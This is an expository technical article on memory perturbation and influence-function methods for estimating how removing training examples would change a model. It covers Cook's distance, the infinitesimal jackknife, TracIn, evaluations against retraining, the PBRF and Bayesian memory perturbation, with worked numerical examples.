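# Memory Perturbation and Influence Methods for Finding the Training Samples and Classes a Model Is Most Sensitive To

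## What it means for a model to be sensitive to its training data

Memory perturbation and influence methods estimate, without retraining a machine-learning model, how it would change if some of its training data were removed. Statisticians developed the early versions in the 1970s to find the observations that most affected a regression. Machine-learning researchers later adapted them to neural networks, and use them to look for mislabelled examples, trace a prediction back to the data behind it, and predict how well a model will do on new data. In *The Memory Perturbation Equation*, Nickl, Xu and colleagues (2023) used Bayesian statistics to derive an equation that includes several of the older methods as special cases.

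### Loss, parameters and curvature

A supervised model is a formula that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the probability that the photograph shows a dog. The formula has adjustable numbers called parameters, ranging from one for a straight line through the origin to billions for a large language model. A loss function measures how far the model's output for each training example is from the correct label. The training loss is the sum of these values over the training set, often with an added penalty on large parameters. Training adjusts the parameters to make this loss small.

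The gradient of the loss gives, for each parameter, how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. At a minimum of the training loss, the gradients of the individual examples sum to zero, though each one is usually nonzero. Removing an example with a nonzero gradient makes the sum nonzero, so the minimum moves.

How far the minimum moves depends on the curvature of the training loss, given by its matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian. The same missing gradient moves the minimum much further where the loss is nearly flat than where it curves sharply, because with sharp curvature a small shift in the parameters is enough to bring the remaining gradients back into balance.

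Test loss is the loss on examples outside the training set, and a model with low test loss generalises well. A model overfits when it generalises poorly because its parameters have adapted to accidents of the training set, such as noise or wrong labels. Its training loss is then low, but its test loss is not. Cook and Weisberg raised a related concern about ordinary least squares in *Characterizations of an empirical influence function for detecting influential cases in regression*. A few cases can affect the computation so strongly that the fitted model describes their peculiarities better than it describes the overall relationship between the variables.

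### Removing examples and training again

The leave-one-out effect of example i is the difference between a model trained on all n examples and one retrained on the n − 1 examples that remain when i is deleted. Deleting several examples together gives a leave-group-out effect, or a leave-one-class-out effect if the group is every example with one label, such as "shirt". A model is sensitive to an example or a group when removing it changes the model's parameters or predictions a lot.

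These effects are simple to define but take a lot of computation to measure. Each deletion leaves a different training set and so requires its own retraining. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) point out in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* that scoring all n examples therefore takes n retrainings. For 60,000 images and a model that trains in ten minutes, that is 417 days of computing. Leaving out two examples at once doesn't reduce the work, because the resulting model shows only their joint effect. Measuring the effects of groups can take far more retraining, since 60,000 images form about 1.8 billion pairs. In *Rescaled Influence Functions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) describe the true effect of removing a set as infeasible to compute in all but the simplest settings, which is why nearly everyone uses approximations.

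Retraining is still the standard of comparison because people want to know how the model would have turned out without a given sample. A reader commenting on the online explainer *Influence functions* made roughly this point about interpreting models.

Removing a training example can change the model's prediction for that example and its prediction for another input, the query, by different amounts. Suppose a photograph of a car is labeled "truck". A flexible model may reproduce the wrong label for that photograph while classifying every other car correctly. Deleting the photograph then changes the prediction for it a great deal but hardly changes the predictions for other cars. In their experiments, Rubinstein and Hopkins separately record the change in test predictions, in test loss, and in what they call self-loss, the loss on a training set that still includes the removed examples.

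### The exact answer for linear regression

In linear regression nobody needs to retrain, because there is a formula for the result. The simplest case is a line through the origin, y = θx, with half the squared error as the loss. Write H for the sum of the squared inputs; with only one parameter the Hessian is a single number, and this is it. The best slope is

θ = (sum of all xy) / H.

Deleting example i takes one term out of each sum, so the new slope is

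θ₋ᵢ = (sum of all xy − xᵢyᵢ) / (H − xᵢ²).

Now let eᵢ = θxᵢ − yᵢ be the prediction error, the model's output for the example minus its label. Subtracting the old slope from the new one, and using the fact that the sum of all xy equals θH, gives

θ₋ᵢ − θ = xᵢeᵢ / (H − xᵢ²).

Multiplying by xᵢ turns the change in slope into a change in the prediction for example i. With vᵢ = xᵢ²/H, that change is

vᵢeᵢ / (1 − vᵢ).

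The same expression holds for any number of inputs. Nickl and colleagues derive it with the Sherman–Morrison formula, a standard identity for the inverse of a matrix after a simple change to it, and v becomes xᵢᵀH⁻¹xᵢ. They call v the prediction variance because, in the Bayesian reading of regression, it is the uncertainty of the model's output at that input. The older name is leverage. It depends only on the inputs, so an example has high leverage when its inputs are unusual. Without a penalty term, leverage lies between 0 and 1. Penn State's *Influential Points*, a course text, distinguishes high leverage from being an outlier, which means having a label far from the predicted value. The formula multiplies error by leverage, so an example has little effect if it has a large error but almost no leverage, or a fair amount of leverage but almost no error.

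Since v/(1 − v) is positive, the change has the same sign as e, so removing an example moves the model's prediction for that example further from its label. The model's predictions for other queries can get better or worse.

Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, made the deletion formula into a practical tool. The objection Cook had to meet was that checking n points seemed to require n + 1 regressions, and the formula, which Cook took from earlier work, gets everything from a single fit. The resulting measure, now known as Cook's distance, is

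D = (t²/p) × v/(1 − v),

where p is the number of parameters and t is the error divided by its standard error. It places the shift in the parameters on the scale of a confidence region. A value of D might mean, for instance, that deleting the point moves the estimate to the edge of the 50% region, which Cook thought could be cause for concern.

One of Cook's examples, which uses US employment figures for 1947 to 1962 and six economic variables, shows why the product matters. The year with the largest standardised error is 1956, but deleting it has comparatively little effect on the estimate. The year with the largest D is 1951, the first full year of the Korean War, and deleting it moves the estimate to the edge of the 35% region. Because 1951 had neither the largest error nor the largest leverage, an analyst looking at either measure alone would have missed it.

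### Lowering the weight a little

Most models have no formula for the effect of deleting a training example. That effect can be approximated by slightly reducing the example's weight in the training loss, finding how fast the model changes, and extrapolating to full removal.

The ordinary jackknife omits one observation at a time, which is equivalent to giving it zero weight, recomputes the estimate, and uses the spread of the results to judge the estimate's variance and bias. *The Infinitesimal Jackknife* (Jaeckel, 1972), a Bell Laboratories memorandum, instead reduces the observation's weight slightly and takes the limit as the reduction goes to zero. This replaces n recomputations with n derivatives. For the slope of a regression line with suitably scaled inputs, the derivative is the point's position multiplied by its residual, the same product of input and error that appears in the deletion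 formula.

Jaeckel connected these derivatives with the "influence curve" that Frank Hampel had defined in a 1968 thesis, which describes how an estimate changes when a small mass of data is added at a given point. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, treated it as essentially the first derivative of an estimator and used it to study robustness. The influence functions now used for neural networks descend from this work, although neither Jaeckel nor Hampel was trying to explain a particular model's predictions. Giordano, Stephenson and colleagues (2019), in *A Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife*, applied the linear approximation to the repeated refitting that cross-validation and the bootstrap require in machine learning.

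For regression one can write down the whole path between full weight and none. If the example's weight falls from 1 to 1 − ε, its prediction changes by

εve / (1 − εv).

The rate of change at ε = 0 is ve, so extrapolating linearly to ε = 1 gives ve as the first-order estimate of the effect of removal. The actual change is ve/(1 − v), so the estimate is too small by a factor of 1 − v.

### Four points

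Suppose we fit y = θx to the points (1,1), (2,2), (3,3) and (4,8). The squared inputs sum to 30 and the products xy sum to 46, so the slope is 46/30 ≈ 1.533. The first three points lie on the line y = x, and the last is well above it.

| Point | Leverage v | Error e | First-order estimate | True change | Estimate ÷ truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 0.033 | 0.533 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.97 |
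| (2,2) | 0.133 | 1.067 | 0.142 | 0.164 | 0.87 |
| (3,3) | 0.300 | 1.600 | 0.480 | 0.686 | 0.70 |
| (4,8) | 0.533 | −1.867 | −0.996 | −2.133 | 0.47 |

The last row is easy to check by hand. Without (4,8), the other three points give a slope of 1, so the prediction at x = 4 drops from 6.133 to 4, a change of −2.133. The first-order estimate is less than half that size.

The estimates rank the four points correctly by size, but they are all too small, only barely for (1,1) and badly for (4,8), which has high leverage. They fall short because the rate of change grows in magnitude as a point loses weight. For (4,8), it goes from −0.996 at full weight to −4.57 at zero weight, because the remaining data constrain the slope less and less. The true change is the average of the rate over the whole path, while the first-order estimate uses only the starting rate.

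High leverage also makes a point's own error look smaller. The fitted line misses (4,8) by 1.867, while the line through the other three points misses it by 4. The ratio is again 1 − v. Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining*, use this identity to study privacy attacks that try to tell whether a given record was in the training data. These attacks rely on the gap between a record's loss when it is in the training set and its loss when it is not. For linear regression with Gaussian inputs, they show that the expected gap is, to first order, proportional to leverage times the squared deviation of the label from the true relationship. The expected gap shrinks roughly as 1/n as the number of training samples n grows.

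At a different query, x = 2, deleting (4,8) lowers the prediction by 1.067, while the first-order estimate is 0.498. The estimate is again 0.47 times the actual change, because this ratio depends on the leverage of the deleted point and not on the query. Cook also proved that, relative to the standard error of the prediction, deleting a point changes no prediction more than the one at that point's own input, so an effect that is negligible there on this scale is negligible at every query. The bound does not hold in raw units, and the prediction at x = 10 falls by 5.33.

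### Ranking, size and harm

An estimate of this kind may correctly rank the examples by how much removing each one changes the model, but get the size of those changes wrong. Even a perfect estimate of the size would not show whether the top-ranked examples make the model worse on new data.

The four points might suggest that ranking is the safe part. It is not guaranteed, even in linear regression. Cook's paper opens with a puzzle about four observations, with the error variance set to 1. Their leverages work out at 0.9, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, and their errors at 0.32, 0.87, 2.12 and 4.5. Deleting them changes their own predictions by 2.85, 2.60, 2.12 and 1.50 respectively. The first-order estimates are 0.28, 0.65, 1.06 and 1.13, which is the exact reverse of the true order. (Cook chose the numbers so that all four have the same Cook's distance, which scales the changes differently.)

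Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, prove a general version for the effect on a separate query. Whenever two particular points differ in leverage, there are labels for which the first-order score picks the wrong example as the most influential. They warn that estimates can correlate highly with true effects and still be wrong on the extreme examples, which are usually the ones people want to find. They also show that even exact single-example effects need not add up to the effect of removing a group.

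Errors in the size of the estimate are easier to correct, at least for simple models. Rubinstein and Hopkins divide each example's first-order estimate by 1 − h, where h is a version of leverage suited to the model. They tested this on logistic regression, a linear model for yes-or-no labels, using image, text and audio data. In each test they removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training set and refitted the model. The uncorrected estimates were typically too small, while the corrected ones were close to the refitted results. The difference faded when there were many more examples than parameters, or when a strong penalty kept the parameters small, because no single example then has much leverage. Modern neural networks often have more parameters than examples, so the conditions that make the uncorrected estimate accurate may not hold for them.

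Whether (4,8) is harmful depends on the test data. Suppose a new observation has x = 5. If its label is 5, in keeping with the first three points, the loss is 3.56 with (4,8) in the training set and zero without it, so (4,8) is harmful. If the label is 10, the loss is 2.72 with (4,8) and 12.5 without it, so (4,8) is the most useful point in the set. Its leverage, its error and its leave-one-out effect on its own prediction are the same in both cases. Zhu and Cangelosi therefore call an example harmful if giving it more weight raises test loss, and helpful if doing so lowers it.

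There is also some theory against reading high sensitivity as a sign of bad data. *Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation* (Cui, 2026) derives how leave-one-out effects on the parameters are distributed across a training set when the number of input variables is comparable to the number of examples. In a simulated yes-or-no task with 4,000 input variables and 8,000 examples, most examples had low or moderate influence, and a small fraction had much more. The influential examples tended to lie near the decision boundary, where the classifier switches from one answer to the other. Every label in the simulation was correct, so mislabelling cannot explain their high influence. The result is for a linear classifier on idealised Gaussian data, which makes it limited evidence about neural networks. A common rule in active learning, the field concerned with choosing which data to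 label, also treats examples near the boundary as the most worth having.

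## Influence functions and their early tests on image classifiers

The first-order estimate for linear regression came from lowering one example's weight slightly and extrapolating to full removal. The same derivation works for any model with a smooth loss if training has reached a minimum, and statisticians call the resulting estimate an influence function. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted it to neural networks. Over the next six years, several groups compared these estimates with actual retraining, mostly on small image datasets, and disagreed about whether the estimates work.

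### Deriving the formula

Let L(θ) be the training loss and ℓᵢ(θ) the loss on example i, and let gᵢ be the gradient of ℓᵢ at the trained parameters. If the weight of example i falls from 1 to 1 − ε, training minimises

L(θ) − εℓᵢ(θ).

Call the new minimum θ(ε). The gradient is zero there, so

∇L(θ(ε)) − ε∇ℓᵢ(θ(ε)) = 0.

This holds for every small ε, so the derivative of the left side with respect to ε is also zero. At ε = 0 that derivative is H(dθ/dε) − gᵢ, where H is the Hessian of the training loss. Hence

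dθ/dε = H⁻¹gᵢ,

and extrapolating to ε = 1 gives the estimated effect of removing the example:

θ₋ᵢ − θ ≈ H⁻¹gᵢ.

For the line through the origin, gᵢ is xᵢeᵢ, and the formula reduces to the earlier first-order estimate. Nickl and colleagues later derived the same formula as a special case of the memory perturbation equation.

Usually people want the effect on a particular query. If g_q is the gradient of the query's loss, the chain rule gives

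change in the query's loss ≈ g_qᵀH⁻¹gᵢ.

A positive value means removing the example raises the query's loss, so the example was helpful. Koh and Liang use the opposite sign because they define influence as the effect of adding weight to an example. They also average the loss over the n examples instead of summing it, which puts a factor of 1/n in front of the estimated effect of removal.

The inverse Hessian, H⁻¹, distinguishes influence from a simple measure of similarity. It gives more weight to gradients that point in directions where the loss is flat. Koh and Liang tested its effect using logistic regression to classify handwritten 1s and 7s. Without H⁻¹, every training image with the query's label appeared helpful and every image with the other label appeared harmful. When they included it, many images with the query's label turned out to be harmful.

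Estimating the change in a query's loss involves a second extrapolation, because the loss is also a curve. For the four points from before and a query at x = 5 with label 5, the formula predicts that deleting (4,8) changes the loss by −3.32, and the true change is −3.56. If the label is 10 instead, the formula predicts 2.90 and the true change is 9.78. The first estimate is close only by chance, because two errors nearly cancel. The estimated change in slope is about half the true one, and the straight-line extrapolation of the loss is too steep by a factor of two.

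### Computing it without storing the Hessian

The Hessian of a model with p parameters has p² entries. For a model with 25 million parameters, about the size of a common image classifier, storing the Hessian at four bytes per entry would take 2,500 terabytes, and inverting it would take on the order of p³ operations.

The formula needs only the product of H⁻¹ with a vector. Koh and Liang compute s = H⁻¹g_q once for each query, then take the dot product of s with the gradient of every training example. They find s using Hessian-vector products. The product Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move in the direction v. Automatic differentiation can compute it with roughly as much computation as a gradient, without forming H.

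There are two standard ways to get from these products to s. Conjugate gradients, an iterative method for solving linear systems, looks for the vector t that minimises ½tᵀHt − g_qᵀt, which is s. Each step needs a Hessian-vector product over the whole training set. The alternative is a series. For a number h between 0 and 2,

1/h = 1 + (1 − h) + (1 − h)² + …

and the same identity holds for a matrix once the loss has been scaled down enough. It leads to a simple recursion: start from g_q, and at each step multiply the current vector by I − H and add g_q again. Each step can use the Hessian of a single random example or a small batch, which makes it cheap. This is the LiSSA algorithm. It converges slowly in flat directions. If h is 0.001, the sum is still 37% short after a thousand terms, and Zhu and Cangelosi note that LiSSA often needs thousands of steps.

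Both methods can fail when the curvature is negative in some direction, which often happens in a neural network that has not reached a minimum. The usual remedy is to replace the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix and add a constant λ to its diagonal, which is called damping. The Gauss–Newton matrix is the curvature the loss would have if the network's outputs were linear in its parameters. It has no negative curvature as long as the loss is convex in the outputs, as squared error and cross-entropy (the standard loss for classifiers) are. It may still have zero curvature in some directions, which is why damping is also needed.

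Damping replaces 1/h with 1/(h + λ) in every direction. With λ = 0.01, the estimated movement hardly changes in a direction with curvature 1, but shrinks about a hundredfold in a direction with curvature 0.0001. In a large network many directions are nearly flat, so the choice of λ can greatly change the estimate.

K-FAC avoids the iterative solution by building an approximate Gauss–Newton matrix that is easy to invert. It ignores curvature between layers. Within a layer, an example's gradient is the outer product of the layer's inputs a and the gradient d of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs. The exact curvature is an average over examples of a large matrix that combines aaᵀ and ddᵀ. K-FAC averages aaᵀ and ddᵀ separately, giving two small matrices A and D, and uses their Kronecker product in place of the large matrix. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs then needs two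 matrices of a million entries each, instead of one with a trillion. To multiply a vector by the inverse, K-FAC reshapes the vector into a matrix V the size of the layer's weights and computes D⁻¹VA⁻¹. The approximation is exact only if aaᵀ and ddᵀ are uncorrelated across examples.

The eigenvalue-corrected form, EK-FAC, keeps K-FAC's directions but remeasures the curvature along each one as the average squared gradient in that direction. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used it on language models with up to 52 billion parameters. They found it about as accurate as LiSSA and orders of magnitude faster, though they did not measure accuracy against retraining (see below).

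It is unclear how much the correction helps. Zhu and Cangelosi argue that EK-FAC's error should be much smaller than LiSSA's in large models, but their derivation assumes that K-FAC gives the true matrix's directions exactly, so it ignores any error in those directions. In attribution tests on small language models, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, saw no clear improvement from the correction and used plain K-FAC.

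### TracIn

In *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) proposed TracIn, which uses no curvature. When a step of stochastic gradient descent uses example i with step size η, the parameters move by −ηgᵢ, so the query's loss falls by about η g_q·gᵢ. The example's score is the sum of this quantity over every step that used the example.

Doing this exactly would mean replaying the whole training run. In practice TracIn uses k checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved during training:

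score = η₁ g_q(θ₁)·gᵢ(θ₁) + … + ηₖ g_q(θₖ)·gᵢ(θₖ).

In the idealised version, where each step uses one example and the change in loss is computed exactly, the scores of all the training examples add up to the total fall in the query's loss during training.

TracIn's score differs from the leave-one-out effect. It measures the effect of the training steps that used an example in the actual run, and doesn't account for how other examples would have compensated if that example had been missing. If the training set contains two copies of an image, deleting one may change almost nothing, even though both get a high TracIn score. Garima and colleagues consider this an advantage, which it is for tracing a prediction back to its training data, but not for deciding whether to delete an image.

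Their main test measured how well the scores find mislabelled images, not how well they match leave-one-out retraining. They took CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, and gave 10% of the images a plausible wrong label. They then ranked the images by self-influence, the score of a training example with itself as the query. With both methods restricted to the network's last layer, the top 20% of the ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels for TracIn and fewer than 50% for influence functions. They also checked individual steps on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and found a correlation of 0.978 between the predicted and actual changes in a query's loss. The approximation is therefore good for a single step, but this check does not measure how well the total predicts the result of a deletion.

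### The first comparison with retraining

Koh and Liang compared influence functions with retraining, starting with a 7,840-parameter logistic regression model trained on 55,000 MNIST images. They picked a test image that the model got wrong, found the 500 training images with the largest estimated effect on its loss, and retrained without each one in turn. The estimates closely matched the actual changes in a scatter plot, though they give no correlation coefficient in the text. LiSSA's estimates were also close, even though its 50,000 sampled steps were too few to include every training image.

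This was close to the best possible case for influence functions. Logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters has exactly one minimum, so retraining reaches the same parameters wherever it starts.

They ran a harder test on a small convolutional network with 2,616 parameters, trained on a tenth of MNIST for 500,000 steps. The network had not fully converged, since another 500,000 steps reduced the training loss from 0.14 to 0.12. The Hessian had negative curvature, so they added damping of 0.01. For each of the 100 training images with the largest estimated effects on one query, they removed that image and trained for 30,000 more steps from the existing parameters. The predicted and actual changes in loss had a Pearson correlation of 0.86, where 1 is a perfect positive linear relationship.

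Koh and Liang also tested a loss for which the derivation does not hold. A support vector machine is a linear classifier whose loss consists of two straight pieces joined at a corner, so its second derivative does not indicate how close an example is to the corner. The influence estimates were far too large. When they computed the estimates from a version of the loss with a slightly rounded corner, without retraining the original model, the correlation with the actual effects was 0.95.

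Koh and Liang also tested whether the estimates were useful by using a related formula to find the changes to a training image that would most damage a chosen prediction. The network distinguished dogs from fish, and they retrained only its last layer, so the problem was again equivalent to logistic regression. Invisible changes to one training image reversed the prediction on 335 of the 591 test images that the model had classified correctly.

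The evidence for neural networks was one correlation from one very small network, which, unlike most networks in use, had fewer parameters than training images. The comparison included only the images with the largest estimated effects, and retraining started from the original model's parameters, which keeps the new model near the old one.

### Deeper networks

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested whether the result carried over to larger networks. They started with Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers described by four measurements, because the networks for it are small enough to compute the exact Hessian. They trained for 60,000 steps, then removed one flower at a time and trained for another 7,500 steps from the trained parameters. They preferred to measure accuracy with the Spearman correlation, which compares only the order of the predicted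 and actual effects.

A network with one hidden layer of five units reached a Spearman correlation of 0.97 when trained with weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the parameters, and 0.51 without it. Widening the hidden layer from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and the correlation was also considerably lower at a depth of eight layers. Using LiSSA instead of the exact Hessian made little difference, so the approximate inverse was not the main problem in these tests.

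They tested standard image networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each network, they used the test image with the highest loss as the query and removed, one at a time, the 40 training images with the largest estimated effects. The table below lists the networks roughly from shallow to deep, with their Spearman correlations.

| Network | MNIST, weight decay | MNIST, none | CIFAR-10, weight decay | CIFAR-10, none |
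|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.35 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

With weight decay, the correlations fall steadily with depth. Weight decay raises the correlation for every network on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 three of the five networks have higher correlations without it. Small differences are weak evidence because, with 40 images, a Spearman correlation would usually fall between about −0.3 and 0.3 even if there were no real relationship.

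The correlation also depended on which test image was the query and which training images were removed. For LeNet on MNIST, it dropped from 0.51 to 0.29 when the query was a test image with a typical loss. For the small convolutional network, it ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 across queries, and it was much lower when Basu and colleagues removed training images with modest estimated effects instead of those with the largest. Koh and Liang's correlation of 0.86 therefore came from favourable conditions, although Basu and colleagues could reproduce the result.

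Their last experiment used a ResNet-50 and ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images. For each of two random queries, they removed the 50 images with the largest estimated effects, one at a time, and trained for two more passes over the data each time. All the correlations were below 0.15. As a control, they trained for two more passes with nothing removed. One query's loss fell by 0.679 and the other's rose by 0.066 from the extra training alone. They concluded that such changes could outweigh the effect of removing a single image. The low correlations are therefore weak evidence about the accuracy of the estimates, because the retraining did not measure the effect of removal.

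Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, disputed the results on depth and width. They ran the Iris experiments 50 times each, found no statistically significant effect of either on the correlation, and attributed the earlier finding to a lack of repetition and statistical testing. The criticism is fair, but their experiment differed from the original. They retrained only the top layer and computed influence from the last layer's parameters, which may have made the depth of the rest of the network matter less.

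They also objected to the Spearman correlation, giving two cases that both score about 0.85, although the estimates are close to the true effects in one and far from them in the other. This is a good reason to distrust a high correlation but a much weaker reason to dismiss a low one, since accurate estimates would also put clearly different effects in the right order.

A third objection concerned warm-started retraining. After a removal, the query's loss settled smoothly on Iris but jumped about on MNIST. The jumps suggested that the network was leaving its original minimum, contrary to what influence functions assume. Epifano and colleagues also got poor results in their own tests on larger networks. Only a small fully connected network on MNIST gave a significant correlation, and accuracy fell sharply as the number of parameters grew. They left open whether the estimates or the retraining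 caused the poor results.

### Five sources of disagreement

*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) had already proposed a way to find out why influence estimates disagree with full retraining. It places four intermediate calculations between the two, so that each step from one calculation to the next changes only one thing. The difference between neighbouring results shows how much of the disagreement that change accounts for.

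Bae and colleagues start with cold-start retraining, in which training restarts from the network's original random parameters without the removed example. Warm-started retraining begins from the trained parameters instead. Both reach the same minimum if the model has only one, but a network with more parameters than examples has many, and the one it reaches depends on its starting parameters. Bae and colleagues call the difference between the two results the warm-start gap.

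The next calculation is also warm-started, but adds a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖² for moving away from the trained parameters θˢ. Damping an influence function is equivalent to adding this penalty, so a damped estimate approximates retraining with the penalty. The proximity gap is the difference the penalty makes to the result.

The non-convergence gap arises because training usually stops before the loss reaches a minimum. Further training then moves the parameters even with no data removed, as the ImageNet control showed. Bae and colleagues deal with this by replacing the training loss with one that the trained parameters already minimize, in effect using the model's current predictions in place of the labels.

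Linearisation error comes from replacing the network and its loss with simple approximations around the trained parameters, as any first-order estimate does. Solver error arises because LiSSA only approximates the inverse-Hessian product.

To measure these differences, Bae and colleagues removed 20 random training examples, one at a time, for each of several models. To limit random variation, they started cold-start retraining from the original run's initial parameters and kept the same data order for as long as the original run had lasted. The table shows some of the average distances they found between the outputs of neighbouring calculations on the training set. The outputs' scale varies between models, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.

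| Model and data | Warm start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearisation | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, cancer data | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Two-hidden-layer network, FashionMNIST | 2.97 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| LeNet, MNIST | 7.43 | 5.39 | 3.75 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.43 | 4.06 | 4.94 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Autoencoder, MNIST | 20.74 | 14.33 | 11.41 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
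| Small transformer, Penn Treebank text | 57.93 | 30.76 | 61.68 | 5.00 | 3.32 |

In the neural networks, the warm start, the penalty and incomplete training account for nearly all of the disagreement. The errors on the right are small because each example was one of thousands in most of the datasets, and because the penalty keeps the parameters from moving far. The straight-line approximation did badly for (4,8) in the four-point example, where removing one point meant removing a quarter of the data. When Bae and colleagues removed larger fractions of the data, the linearisation error rose sharply.

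They also varied the settings one at a time, using a fully connected network on MNIST. Longer training reduced the non-convergence gap, and stronger weight decay reduced all five components, in line with most of what Basu and colleagues had found. Depth had no strong effect. More damping reduced the linearisation and solver errors but widened the proximity gap, so no choice of the damping strength λ makes every source of disagreement small.

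### The proximal Bregman response function

The calculation just before linearisation includes the warm start, the penalty and the replacement loss. Bae and colleagues call it the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF, and argue that it is what influence functions really approximate in neural networks. For the removal of example i, it is the θ that minimises

(1/n) Σⱼ Dⱼ(f(θ, xⱼ), f(θˢ, xⱼ)) − (1/n) ℓᵢ(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖².

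Here f(θ, xⱼ) is the network's output for example j, and Dⱼ is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far the new output is from the old one. For outputs y and yˢ it equals

ℓ(y) − ℓ(yˢ) − ∇ℓ(yˢ)·(y − yˢ),

where ℓ is the loss with example j's label. With half the squared error as the loss, this comes to ½(y − yˢ)², and the label drops out. Minimising the whole expression means making the model worse on example i while changing its other predictions, and its parameters, as little as possible.

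In linear regression, if λ is zero and we start from the least-squares line, the minimum is at θˢ + xᵢeᵢ/(H − xᵢ²), which is the exact deletion formula. The PBRF therefore matches retraining, while the first-order estimate underestimates the change in θ.

In neural networks they differ. For five networks trained on a tenth of MNIST, the next table shows the Spearman correlation between influence estimates of the change in test loss and the change found by each kind of retraining and by the PBRF.

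| Network | Cold start | Warm start | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hidden-layer network | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

The Pearson correlations with the PBRF are between 0.81 and 0.99. With only 20 removals per network, most of the correlations in the two retraining columns are indistinguishable from zero. These retraining correlations are also lower than many that Basu and colleagues reported for warm-started retraining, probably in part because Bae and colleagues removed random examples, while Basu and colleagues removed the 40 images with the largest estimates. Most random examples have very small effects, which other changes can easily hide.

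The two papers disagree about whether a warm start matters. Basu and colleagues found that warm-started retraining gave similar parameters and correlations to retraining from scratch, and they used this to justify the warm start, which takes less compute. Bae and colleagues found that, in most of their networks, the warm-start gap was among the largest sources of disagreement between influence estimates and retraining. So influence estimates that match warm-started retraining well, as Koh and Liang's did, may not match a model trained from scratch without the example.

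In a further test, reported in an appendix, Bae and colleagues continued training twice from the same parameters, once with all the data and once without the chosen example, and took the difference between the results. This removes the effect of training for longer. On MNIST, the Pearson correlation with the influence estimates rose from 0.21 for ordinary warm-started retraining to 0.73, and the Spearman correlation rose from −0.14 to 0.53. On a dataset about the energy use of buildings, the Pearson correlation rose from 0.44 to 0.92. Some of the apparent failure of influence functions was therefore due to the method of comparison, as Epifano and colleagues later suspected. This result is more persuasive than agreement with the PBRF because it still tests the estimates against real training on real labels.

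Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate a different quantity, the PBRF, and so are not fragile. Their argument is convincing for incomplete training, since nobody who asks about the effect of one photograph wants to include the effect of extra training. It is weaker for the other two gaps. Finding out how the model would have turned out without a photograph requires retraining from a cold start, and the estimates had almost no relation to the results of that retraining. The penalty also depends on the damping λ, which the analyst chooses, so two people who choose different values are estimating different quantities, even though each could match their own version of the PBRF perfectly.

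A score that poorly predicts the effect of retraining may still be useful for some purposes, such as finding wrong labels. Bae and colleagues gave random labels to 10% of their MNIST training images and ranked all the images by self-influence computed with the PBRF. Checking the top 20% found more than 80% of the wrong labels. Ranking with influence functions also worked much better than checking images at random.

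Grosse and colleagues used the PBRF as their standard because earlier work had found that influence functions poorly match the results of retraining neural networks. They found EK-FAC about as accurate as LiSSA when measured against the PBRF. They did not examine how well the PBRF captures the effects of training that people care about. Because the PBRF stays close to the trained parameters, they expect influence functions to miss larger changes, such as a network reorganising how it represents its inputs.

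## How the memory perturbation equation works

The memory perturbation equation (MPE) of Nickl and colleagues starts from Bayes' rule, under which removing an example means dividing the posterior by that example's likelihood. Influence functions instead assume that training has reached a minimum, but neural-network training usually stops earlier.

### Dividing an example out

In Bayesian statistics, a model's parameters have a probability distribution instead of a single value. The prior is the distribution before any data arrive, and the posterior is the distribution afterwards. An example's likelihood is how probable that example would be if the parameters were θ. Bayes' rule multiplies all of these together:

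posterior ∝ prior × likelihood of example 1 × … × likelihood of example n,

where ∝ means "equal up to a constant". Each example contributes one factor. Dividing by that factor gives exactly the posterior for the other n − 1 examples, with no need to go back to the data.

Suppose θ is the probability that a coin lands heads, and the prior on θ is uniform. Each head multiplies the distribution by θ, and each tail multiplies it by 1 − θ. After seven heads and three tails, the posterior is proportional to θ⁷(1 − θ)³, which is a Beta distribution with mean 8/12, or 0.667. Removing one tail divides the posterior by 1 − θ. The result is proportional to θ⁷(1 − θ)², which has mean 8/11, or 0.727.

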